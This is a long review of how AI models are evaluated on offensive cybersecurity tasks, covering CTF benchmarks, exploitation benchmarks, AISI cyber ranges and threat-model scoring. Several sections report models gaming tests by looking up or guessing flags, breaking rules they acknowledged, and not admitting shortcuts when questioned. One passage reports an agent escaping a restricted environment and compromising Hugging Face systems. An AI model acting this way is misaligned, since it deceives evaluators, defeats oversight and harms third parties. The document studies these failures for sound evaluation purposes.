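Stricter instructions changed which shortcuts the models tried. Look-ups fell from 161 runs under the baseline prompt to 25 under the severe one. Attempts to read answers from the test environment rose from 15 under the baseline prompt to 29 under the standard one, then fell to 20 under the severe one. In seven runs under the severe prompt, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning but broke it. Eight models still had at least one pass that involved a shortcut, so a prompt cannot replace a properly sealed environment.

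In a blog summary of the paper *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) counts four models that cheated more when the instructions forbade it. *Every Model Cheats* attributes such increases to ordinary variation between runs, which is the safer interpretation because each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt.

These results also bear on whether Cybench is saturated. Kouremetis and colleagues point out that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports near-perfect scores but no audit of the traces. In their own baseline runs, the model passed 20 of 23 challenges, 15 of them cleanly. Under the severe prompt, it passed 18 challenges, 17 of them cleanly. Shortcuts may have inflated Anthropic's figure, but these results don't establish that, because the two groups used different harnesses and limits.

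### Why earlier audits found so few shortcuts

In 2025, CAISI searched its old Cybench traces and found only four successes that depended on looking up a solution online. It attributes three to GPT-5 and one to o3, and found none among the other models it checked, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1. Hamin and Edelman put the share at 0.3% of runs and describe it as a lower bound. Kouremetis and colleagues report that the April 2026 Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and colleagues found shortcuts in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

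| Audit | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, November 2025 | Share of all Cybench runs that succeeded through a look-up | 0.3% |
| Meerkat, April 2026 | Share of successful Cybench runs that involved a shortcut | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, July 2026, baseline prompt | Share of successful Cybench runs in which the model used or attempted a shortcut | 37.1% |

Part of the gap arises because CAISI divided by all runs, not just successful ones. By that measure, the 78 baseline passes with shortcuts make up 15.4% of 506 runs, still about fifty times CAISI's figure. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted the search query itself, whereas Meerkat counted only confirmed use of a published solution. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model it checked for guessing tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and no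 guess worked.

Kouremetis and colleagues offer the further explanation that other evaluators' prompts may already have discouraged cheating. This doesn't fit CAISI, which says its earlier Cybench instructions failed to forbid models from looking up flags or walkthroughs.

The search tool probably accounts for more of the gap. CAISI's agents reached the internet through general-purpose programming tools, while Kouremetis and colleagues gave theirs a dedicated search tool. Of the baseline runs with shortcuts, 96% involved the web. The CTF-Abacus runs used D-CIPHER, a harness to which the *CTFusion* researchers had to add web search, and only 17 of the 1,056 flags came from memory or a look-up. The models were also newer, and no audit has compared runs that differed only in whether the models had the search tool.

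*CTFusion* comes closest to such a test. On NYU CTF Bench, D-CIPHER solved 12.59% of the challenges without web search and 24.07% with it. The researchers found 71 cases of cheating in the traces of the version with web search. In 63 the agent copied the flag, and in 8 it followed a published solution. However, they had also changed the prompt so that the agent began each challenge with a search, which makes look-ups more likely than just making the tool available would.

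AISI's audit, also from July 2026, covered its own security tests rather than Cybench. AISI used a monitoring model to check the traces of five models and found that all five had attempted shortcuts. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026), which took the figures from AISI's charts. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed cases.

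Three of the models also appear in the study by Kouremetis and colleagues.

| Model | AISI's tests | Baseline prompt | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

For all three, AISI's rate lies between the rates for the baseline and severe prompts. AISI's tasks come with rules, so this is consistent with stated rules reducing shortcuts, but the tasks and counting methods also differ.

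Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted shortcuts. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. It says that it reviews traces by hand before publishing capability results and that, to its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

Asking a model how it obtained a flag is a poor alternative to an audit. When AISI asked models about their runs, the models did not reliably admit to attempted shortcuts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not dependable either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions in question.

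Cutting off the internet entirely would prevent legitimate uses as well as the look-ups. CAISI's agents mostly went online to install software, and some consulted documentation or a public database of factored numbers. In its security tests, CAISI now lets agents install software and visit a list of approved sites, and it states these rules in the prompt.

### Live contests and altered challenges

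Sealing the environment does not prevent contamination, because the model still has what it learned in training. *CTFusion* avoids the problem by entering agents in live contests. All the agents share one team account, and the system forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so they barely affect the competition.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two harnesses in five contests held in 2025. With up to three attempts per challenge, the average pass rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on the older challenges in NYU CTF Bench. The two sets seem about equally hard based on ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks contests, but the researchers call these ratings coarse and acknowledge that they cannot separate difficulty from contamination. The three models finished in the same order on both sets. Reusing old challenges may therefore distort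 comparisons between models less than it distorts their scores, though three models, all now outdated, are weak evidence for this.

In another test, the researchers told GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to use prior knowledge of the challenge. Together the models passed 35 of 360 challenge attempts, compared with 49 without the instruction. *CTFusion* takes the drop as a sign of contamination, but the instruction also told the models to rely only on their own reasoning, which may have discouraged them from using general security knowledge.

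A more direct test is to ask a model for the flag without giving it the challenge files. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this for 88 reverse engineering challenges. Given only the descriptions, models reproduced some of the flags from picoCTF, the practice platform behind InterCode-CTF, but showed very little recall of those from NYU CTF Bench. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which presents an agent that revises its own methods during a task, checked successful NYU runs for flags that an agent submitted before examining the target, or that nothing in the trace supported. These runs generally did not follow this pattern, though the paper notes that the check cannot rule out earlier exposure to published solutions.

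Honarvar and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a challenge's Python code so that it looks different but behaves the same and the same attack still works. They took 16 challenges, 2 from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF, and tested 24 versions of each, including the original. They ran nine models in 13 configurations, five times on every version.

| Version of the code | Share of attempts that succeeded |
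|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names for variables and functions | 97.3% |
| One kind of irrelevant material added | 88.5% to 97.0% |
| Several kinds added together | 64.0% |
| New names and several kinds added | 55.7% |
| Heavily obfuscated by a separate program | 28.4% |

Renaming made almost no difference, so the models were not relying on familiar names in the code. They did worse on obfuscated code, which is evidence that they had not memorised the flags. Obfuscation makes code harder to read without changing its behaviour, so a model that remembered the answer should have done about as well as before. Some of the remaining successes came from the three challenges that only require running a script, which the models solved however the code looked.

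The agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens in 97.9% of all failures, and only 1.1% resulted from wrong flags, so the lower scores on heavily altered code don't necessarily reflect weak understanding. The models made about twice as many tool calls on code with several kinds of added material as on the original, and AISI's work on token budgets suggests that a higher limit would have let some of these runs succeed. The researchers had also deliberately chosen challenges that earlier models could solve reliably, so the results may not hold for harder ones.

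Benkraouda and colleagues renamed or paraphrased the challenges without changing their programs, and agents still solved most of those they had solved before. The traces show that on hard challenges, agents usually mapped out the program's structure but failed to understand what it computed, and few of these failed runs succeeded with a larger budget. Successful agents went on from analysis to write a program that would produce the answer. CTF-Abacus found a similar difference. Agents wrote such a program in 35.7% of the flag recoveries that followed an attack and in 12.2% of the unsupported ones.

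A model that has read a published solution could remember the method and apply it to renamed or rewritten code. No alteration that keeps the same attack can rule this out. New challenges can rule it out, but evaluators have to show that the new challenges are as hard as the old ones before comparing scores.

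## Exploitation tests on real software and whole networks

Since 2025, researchers have released exploitation tasks based on vulnerabilities in widely used software, and AISI has built increasingly difficult cyber ranges. These targets are larger and more realistic than CTF challenges, but a low score can be harder to interpret. CTF challenges are designed to be solvable, whereas a weakness in a web browser or company network may not be exploitable, so nobody may know how many of the tasks are possible.

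### Triggering a bug and exploiting it

Suppose again that an unusual file name crashes the image service's web server. Anyone who can upload a file can trigger this bug. To read other users' pictures, an attacker would have to turn the crash into control over the server, which is much harder and may be impossible.

CyberGym, released in 2025, tests whether a model can produce an input that reproduces a known vulnerability. The model does not have to gain anything by doing so. The benchmark contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 large software projects, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) explain in *ExploitGym* that the original versions of these programs contain sanitizers, which are checks that halt a program at its first memory error, so a successful input causes a crash that software can detect.

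CVE-Bench, also from 2025, requires working attacks on 40 web application vulnerabilities taken from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* reports that performance on CVE-Bench was 3.5 to 6 times lower than on CTF challenges, and that AXE, an agent system from 2026, succeeded on 12 of the 40 (30%). The drop supports critics who doubt that CTF scores carry over to real software, although the applications may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to realism. Both figures predate the strongest models of late 2026.

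A language model can be good at triggering vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. Wang and colleagues considered Claude Opus 4.6 good enough at CyberGym's task to produce triggering inputs that were missing from their own benchmark, ExploitGym, but it exploited only 15 of the 898 vulnerabilities in ExploitGym.

### ExploitGym

In each ExploitGym task, the agent gets the source code, a description of a vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and must write a working exploit. By default it does not get the patch, which would reveal the bug's cause. The benchmark, published in May 2026, has 520 tasks on ordinary programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 are on V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 are on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

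To read the flag, the agent must make the target run code with privileges that the agent should not have. The software generates a new flag for each environment, so the agent can't succeed by remembering one from training. The agent must also use the supplied vulnerability. A second AI agent reads the trace and decides whether it did, or whether it relied on an easier vulnerability or copied a published exploit.

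In the main tests, Wang and colleagues switched off the standard defences and the models' safety filters, and allowed one attempt of up to two hours per task. They then switched the defences back on and repeated the tasks at which the models had succeeded.

| Model | Flags | Successes | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
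| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17.5% of the vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4%. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel, where no model outside the top two succeeded more than once. Kernel tasks are harder because many programs share the kernel's memory, some bugs depend on timing that the attacker cannot fully control, and a crash reveals little about what went wrong.

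The gap between flags and successes is largest for the strongest models. Mythos Preview captured 69 flags, and GPT-5.5 captured 90, without using the supplied vulnerability in the way the task required. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Less often, it decided that the supplied vulnerability could not be exploited and searched the program for another.

Whether those flags should count depends on the purpose of the test. A developer deciding how urgently to fix a particular bug needs the number of successes. The number of flags is more useful for estimating what an attacker could do, since an attacker does not care which flaw works. By that measure, the two models are nearly equal. However, the models may have captured some of the extra flags by recalling published flaws in old versions of software rather than discovering the flaws themselves.

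The second agent's judgements seem reliable. Experts labelled 58 traces, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 56. Opus 4.6's two errors were among the 28 traces that the experts had rejected, and in both it credited an exploit that had used an unrelated bug. Both models judged GPT-5.5's runs, and people settled the disagreements, but only Opus 4.6 judged Mythos Preview's. At its error rate on the rejected traces, Opus 4.6 would have wrongly credited about five of Mythos Preview's exploits, far fewer than the 37 that separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview also received adjusted instructions, which may have helped it.

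Standard defences stopped most of the exploits. They include placing a program's memory at unpredictable addresses and isolating the memory that a web page's code can reach. With these defences on, Mythos Preview repeated 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 repeated 18%. The true effect of the defences may be somewhat smaller, because an agent that succeeded once might fail on a second attempt even under the same conditions. In one case, GPT-5.4 turned a V8 bug that crashed only a developers' test version into control over the normal version, but it could not with the defences on.

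### Reading a low ExploitGym score

A model can fail an ExploitGym task for reasons other than lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6, and its traces show that it often gave up early after deciding that a vulnerability was not exploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons, and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

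When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. The two-hour score therefore understates what Mythos Preview can do, much as CTF scores obtained with small token budgets understate what models can do.

Some of the vulnerabilities may also be impossible to exploit. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task, so they cannot say what the highest achievable score is. Their runs, including the longer ones, succeeded on 239 different tasks in total.

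GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy noze. If that is a share of all 898 tasks, the model produced about 381 exploits, more than all the models in the May study combined. The score is comparable with Mythos Preview's 17.5% only if the time limit, defences and scoring were the same, so the increase, though too large to dismiss, may not be entirely due to the model.

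Benchmarks that use old vulnerabilities also risk contamination. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another exploitation benchmark. According to noze, the score was 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The gap may reflect contamination or a difference in difficulty, as with *CTFusion*'s comparison of old and new CTF challenges, but the lower score is the safer guide to how the model would do against a newly discovered bug.

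ExploitGym also led to an unplanned demonstration of skill in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on it without safeguards, in an environment with limited internet access. Decipher reports that an agent trying to solve the benchmark exploited a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A flag obtained this way would not count as a success under ExploitGym's rules, because the agent did not use the supplied vulnerability. But finding an unknown flaw and compromising real systems is stronger evidence of offensive ability than many of the successes that do count. It was also a much more serious failure of isolation than the network scan that Al-Kaswan and colleagues stopped.

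### Private targets in BB Arena

Unlike ExploitGym, BB Arena does not give the agent the source code or tell it which bug to work on. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports results for 100 private websites and APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data), called labs. The operators built the labs from their own security research and do not publish them, so models should not have seen them in training.

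Each lab has four stages, from a first break to a complete attack, and the agent must prove all four to solve the lab. A stage counts when the lab's own software has detected the action and the agent's trace contains a proof specific to that copy of the lab. This is stricter than DeepRed's checkpoints, which require a model or a person to interpret the trace. It also prevents the agent from passing by guessing a flag.

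On 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 22 labs solved, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. These figures include second attempts at labs that a model failed the first time. Claude Opus 5 proved 178 of the 400 stages. The 22 labs it solved account for 88 of these. It often completed part of a lab that it could not finish, since the remaining 90 stages average slightly more than one for each of the other 78 labs.

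The top three models differ by only one lab, which is too little to matter, but their costs differ greatly. Claude Opus 5's runs cost $923, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's cost $33. An attacker who can choose among targets might get more from many runs of the cheaper model.

Current models may be able to solve more labs than the best score of 22. BB Arena tested 31 configurations, each a model at one level of effort, and left 11 out of the ranking because safety refusals had stopped them in more than ten labs. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.2 Astra appears in the ranking. Among the ranked models, newer ones did not always do better. GPT-6 Sol solved 5 labs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12, but GPT-6 Sol spent only about 6 minutes on each lab, compared with 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

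Because the labs are private, outside researchers cannot inspect them to judge how difficult or realistic they are. BB Arena also offers black-box labs for training AI models, which may give it a commercial interest in showing that current models have much to learn. Its results are good evidence that many models still struggle to complete attacks on unfamiliar web targets in under half an hour, but weaker evidence about how the strongest models would perform with more time.

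### The Last Ones

An attacker may enter a company's network through one machine, find a password there, use it on a second machine and repeat this until they reach something valuable. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI began building its own cyber ranges because adapted CTF challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

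The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company network. The attacker's goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and includes exploring the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and analysing unfamiliar software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

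AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, and about 18, just over half the attack, in the seven it did not complete. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Results kept improving with more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt.

A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Each version made only ten attempts, so the improvement could be due to chance. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

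AISI had deliberately left a complete attack path through The Last Ones, as the designer of a CTF challenge does. A model still had to find each step and recover from mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports AISI's narrow conclusion that the result showed an ability to attack small, weakly defended company systems after gaining access to the network.

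### Zero Energy

AISI designed its next major test, Zero Energy, without a planted attack path. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes it as a test of whether models can find and exploit an attack path in a company network that has undergone threat modelling and a security design review. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

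The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its accounts and machines are managed through Microsoft's Active Directory and divided into three separate collections, called forests, one each for general business, administrators and researchers. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines.

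Each model started on a separate machine with network access but no account in the company's domains. AISI told it to take control of the Windows systems in the research domain but did not suggest a method. To prove it had succeeded, the model had to recover a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password.

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run was lost to an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

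Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability on this range. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

- chance of succeeding in all 12 runs = *p*^12

A model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve this result only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is probably higher than that. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs gives 76%. Both figures apply only to this network.

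GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median run of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429. Its median run used 73 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million allowed on The Last Ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, but that does not measure how long a human attacker would need to break into it.

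### What Zero Energy adds about design-level skill

A network with a planted route has at least one way to combine its parts into an attack, but specialists had reviewed Zero Energy's design to prevent such attacks. The models had to work out which services accepted requests from which others, what each account was allowed to do and how one setting could make another weakness useful. A threat modeller needs the same kind of understanding, but usually starts with a diagram. According to AISI's report, as quoted by Zorz, the models "combined what they learned across systems" while attacking the hardened services.

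The models also exploited a configuration error in the range itself. A router accepted traffic from their machine as though it came from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The router was supposed to enforce a trust boundary, but one wrong setting opened a way across it. A design review could have missed the problem, because the intended architecture was sound and the fault was in the configuration. The temporary link in the image service creates a similar way across a trust boundary.

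The case for design-level skill is weaker if the models succeeded mainly by finding new flaws inside individual services. AISI emphasises that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Their work drew on network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. Much of that is deep research into single components, which a model could do well without being able to judge an architecture well. The results are evidence of both kinds of skill, but they do not show how much each contributed.

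As in a CTF challenge, the model needs only one path to succeed, and twelve successes by the same path would expose no more weaknesses than one. It can also pursue dozens of mistaken ideas, losing only time and tokens. Success on Zero Energy therefore can't be converted into recall or precision.

The result does weaken the broader objection that exploitation tasks only reward finding weaknesses somebody put there. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models identified attack paths that AISI had not intentionally placed. A model that can do this has at least some of the knowledge needed for a design review, even if nobody has tested whether it would report that knowledge well.

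### Limits on the Zero Energy result

The router error also limits the result. AISI says that the models effectively started with a foothold in the network, though without login credentials. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models could move through the network and take control of the research domain, but not that they could break in from outside. Thesis9 reports that AISI will test these two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

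No security team watched the network or responded to the attack. Security software ran automatically, but the median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a real team time to notice unusual activity, isolate machines and change passwords. A model that is good at attacking may not be good at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%, but on tasks that tested evasion they scored 52% and 51%.

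AISI also turned off a set of Windows features that isolate credentials from the rest of the system, because they did not work well on simulated machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. A fully protected network might have blocked the paths that the models used. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. The Irregular and Zero Energy results do not necessarily conflict, because the two evaluations used different targets and Zero Energy, without these protections, was not fully hardened.

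The network was small and on-premises, with no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems. It could be easier or harder to attack than a typical company's network, because a larger network offers more ways in but takes more work to understand. The lack of cloud services is a serious gap for assessing design-level competence, since cloud settings and permissions are a large part of what modern design reviews examine.

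AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the runs measure what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. The difference can be large. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of ExploitGym runs before the agent used any tools, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit. That test used an older model, and its instructions were ordinary, so it does not show how well the filters would work against someone trying to get around them.

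Most of these limits make the result less impressive, but others suggest that it understates what the models can do. A better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent might have produced faster or more ambitious attacks. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable for what these models can do on Zero Energy but may not hold for better defended networks.

### ARTEMIS and professional testers on a live network

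Tests on simulated networks rarely include a human score for comparison. The ARTEMIS study by Lin and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with professional penetration testers on a live network. According to *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, the agents found 9 vulnerabilities and the human testers found 49.

These totals compare one agent with a group of people, and a group's total grows with its size and the hours its members work. If ten testers each found five vulnerabilities with no overlap, their total would be 50, but an agent that found 9 would still have found more than any one of them. Ranking the agent fairly requires each tester's own results, the severity of the findings, and the share of reports that were wrong.

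The totals are a better measure of coverage. Zero Energy rewards a single path to a single goal, while a penetration test is supposed to give the owner a list of problems to fix. If the testers found 49 real vulnerabilities and the agents 9, the agents missed at least 40 that people found. An owner who relied on the agents alone would have left those open, however well the agents compared with any individual tester. The study dates from 2025, before any model had completed The Last Ones, so the gap may be much smaller for current models.

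## Threat models scored against expert reference models

A threat model, like a penetration tester's report, should cover all of a system's serious weaknesses. ACSE-Eval, which Munshi and colleagues published in May 2025, is the clearest public test that checks this coverage against an expert's reference model. Models must write threat models for AWS systems whose risks lie in settings and in the connections between services, so the task is much closer to a design review than a CTF challenge is. The scoring is less convincing than the task, because a model can earn much of the credit with the right category labels or familiar wording.

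### Building and running ACSE-Eval

The dataset has 100 scenarios, each with an architecture specification, the infrastructure as code (IaC) that implements it, documented vulnerabilities and a threat model. Engineers built the scenarios with help from language-model agents, then deployed and tested the code. Without this check, the code could describe a connection that AWS would reject, and the experts and language models would be analysing a system that cannot exist. Two security engineers wrote each threat model, which is the reference for scoring.

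In a scenario like the image service, a model could spot public storage from a single line of the infrastructure-as-code (IaC). To find the problem with temporary links, it would have to trace the web server's permissions to the storage.

Munshi and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each under four conditions. The models received the IaC either alone or with diagram code, which describes the architecture's parts and connections in a form that software can draw. They received each of these inputs with no worked examples (zero-shot) and with three (three-shot).

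### Threat Framework Coverage

The main measure is Threat Framework Coverage (TFC), which compares the model's answer with the experts' threat model in terms of a standard security framework:

- TFC = reference items that the model identified ÷ all reference items × 100

This is recall, expressed as a percentage. Munshi and colleagues apply it to STRIDE, the OWASP Top 10 and ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques. They also measure coverage of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of weakness types, and of the AWS services that the experts' threat models name. The table gives the best result from any model under any condition.

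| What the model has to identify | Possible labels | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE categories | 6 | 98.7% |
| OWASP Top 10 categories | 10 | 90.0% |
| AWS services | Many, but the scenario's code names those in use | 56.0% |
| ATT&CK techniques | Hundreds | 49.9% |
| CWE weakness types | Hundreds | 39.1% |

GPT-4.1 had the best scores for AWS services and CWE, both with diagram code and three examples. Its lead on CWE depends on the examples. In the zero-shot conditions, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were less than one percentage point apart, well within the paper's reported margins of about two points.

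The two frameworks with the fewest labels have the highest scores. Models may be better at recognizing broad categories of threat than precise ones, but a short list of labels is also easier to cover by guessing.

### Full marks for naming every category

The paper describes the ATT&CK task as "classifying MITRE ATT&CK codes", which suggests that a model scores by giving the same label as the experts, although the paper doesn't state the matching rule. If matching works this way, a model could get full marks on STRIDE without reading the scenario.

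Suppose the experts' threat model for the image service contains threats in four categories: spoofing, tampering, information disclosure and elevation of privilege. A model that always lists all six STRIDE categories has identified all four:

- TFC = 4 ÷ 4 × 100 = 100%
- precision = 4 ÷ 6 = 67%

The result would be the same for any system, because the experts can't use a category that is missing from the model's list. Naming all ten OWASP categories would have the same effect. The formula would even reward a model for listing every technique in ATT&CK, although a reader would notice an answer with hundreds of entries.

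The 98.7% score does not prove that any model did this, since a model that understood every scenario would score about as well. A fixed answer that lists all six categories for every scenario would be a useful baseline, because only a model's margin over it could count as evidence of understanding.

Reporting precision would also help. Carleton University researchers did so when they tested whether five models could assign STRIDE categories to six threats to 5G mobile networks. They also used F1, which combines the two ratios:

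- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a threat belongs to two of six categories and a model names all six, the model's recall is 100% but its precision is 33%, so its F1 is only 50%.

High recall can come with low precision. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark based on the work of threat analysts, models sorted articles about threats with recall that was often above 0.90, while precision was below 0.40. Sorting articles is a different task from threat modelling, so these figures don't apply to ACSE-Eval.

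Another way to measure false alarms is to include safe examples. The Deception Benchmark from AWS tests whether models can tell real vulnerabilities from code that looks risky but is safe, using 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages. A version for architectures could include two copies of the image service, only one of which checks who owns a picture before issuing a link. A model that reported a missing ownership check in both would lose credit for the false report, which ACSE-Eval's coverage formula would not penalize.

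### When a correct finding gets no credit

Matching by label could also make models look worse than they are. The missing ownership check in the image service could reasonably go under several CWE entries, including missing authorisation, improper access control and authorisation bypass through a user-controlled key. If the experts chose one and the model another, exact matching would count a correct finding as a miss.

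Two competent analysts may also choose different ATT&CK techniques for the same cloud threat when no entry fits it well. *ThreatForest* (2026), which presents a system that generates threats and possible attack paths, notes that the catalogue has known gaps in techniques for cloud-native systems, containers and serverless services. *CyberThreat-Eval* also reports low scores for ATT&CK labels, although its models read accounts of incidents, where attackers' methods should be easier to identify than in a list of settings.

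Munshi and colleagues conclude from the CWE scores that language models are still at an early stage in detecting vulnerabilities. The scores are consistent with that, but the best model's 39.1% coverage does not mean that it overlooked 60.9% of the weaknesses, because it may have described a threat without giving the matching CWE code. Counting the overlooked weaknesses would require reading the answers and checking whether each missing code corresponds to a missing threat.

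This objection applies less to the AWS service scores, because a service usually has one name and that name or an equivalent appears in the code. A low score therefore probably means that the model did not connect a threat to a service that the experts considered affected. However, the measure counts each service separately, so a model that named the web server and the storage would get full credit for both even if it never explained that a temporary link lets a user reach someone else's pictures.

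None of the coverage scores separately measures how well a model reasons about interactions or trust boundaries. A model needs that reasoning to write a good threat model for these scenarios, but it can get many of the labels right without it.

### Diagram code and worked examples

The AWS service scores show how strongly the results depend on what the model receives.

| Model | IaC, no examples | IaC, 3 examples | IaC and diagram, no examples | IaC and diagram, 3 examples |
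|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.6% | 45.8% | 53.4% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 46.0% | 35.7% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | 34.4% | 45.4% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 37.1% | 20.9% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.4% | 20.4% | 24.3% | 12.1% |

Without examples, diagram code raised the scores of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Chat V3 by 6.6 to 9.4 percentage points. The other three models gained less than two points. The diagram may have helped the first group identify which services a threat could reach. It could also have just led them to mention more services, and the coverage score would rise in either case.

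Three worked examples nearly doubled GPT-4o's score. The examples show what the experts consider worth listing and how they format it, and the lack of this information may explain much of GPT-4o's zero-shot shortfall. Formatting had a similar effect on the CTF results of Turtayev and colleagues. The examples made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without the diagram and lowered it slightly with the diagram.

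The rankings therefore depend on the prompts. Without examples or diagram code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed GPT-4.1 by almost 11 points, but with three examples the gap was about four. Shostack + Associates' *Appsec Roundup* (2025), which welcomed an earlier threat-modelling benchmark called TM-Bench, warns that language models are highly sensitive to very small changes in wording. A model that ranks first on a benchmark may not do better on a particular team's questions.

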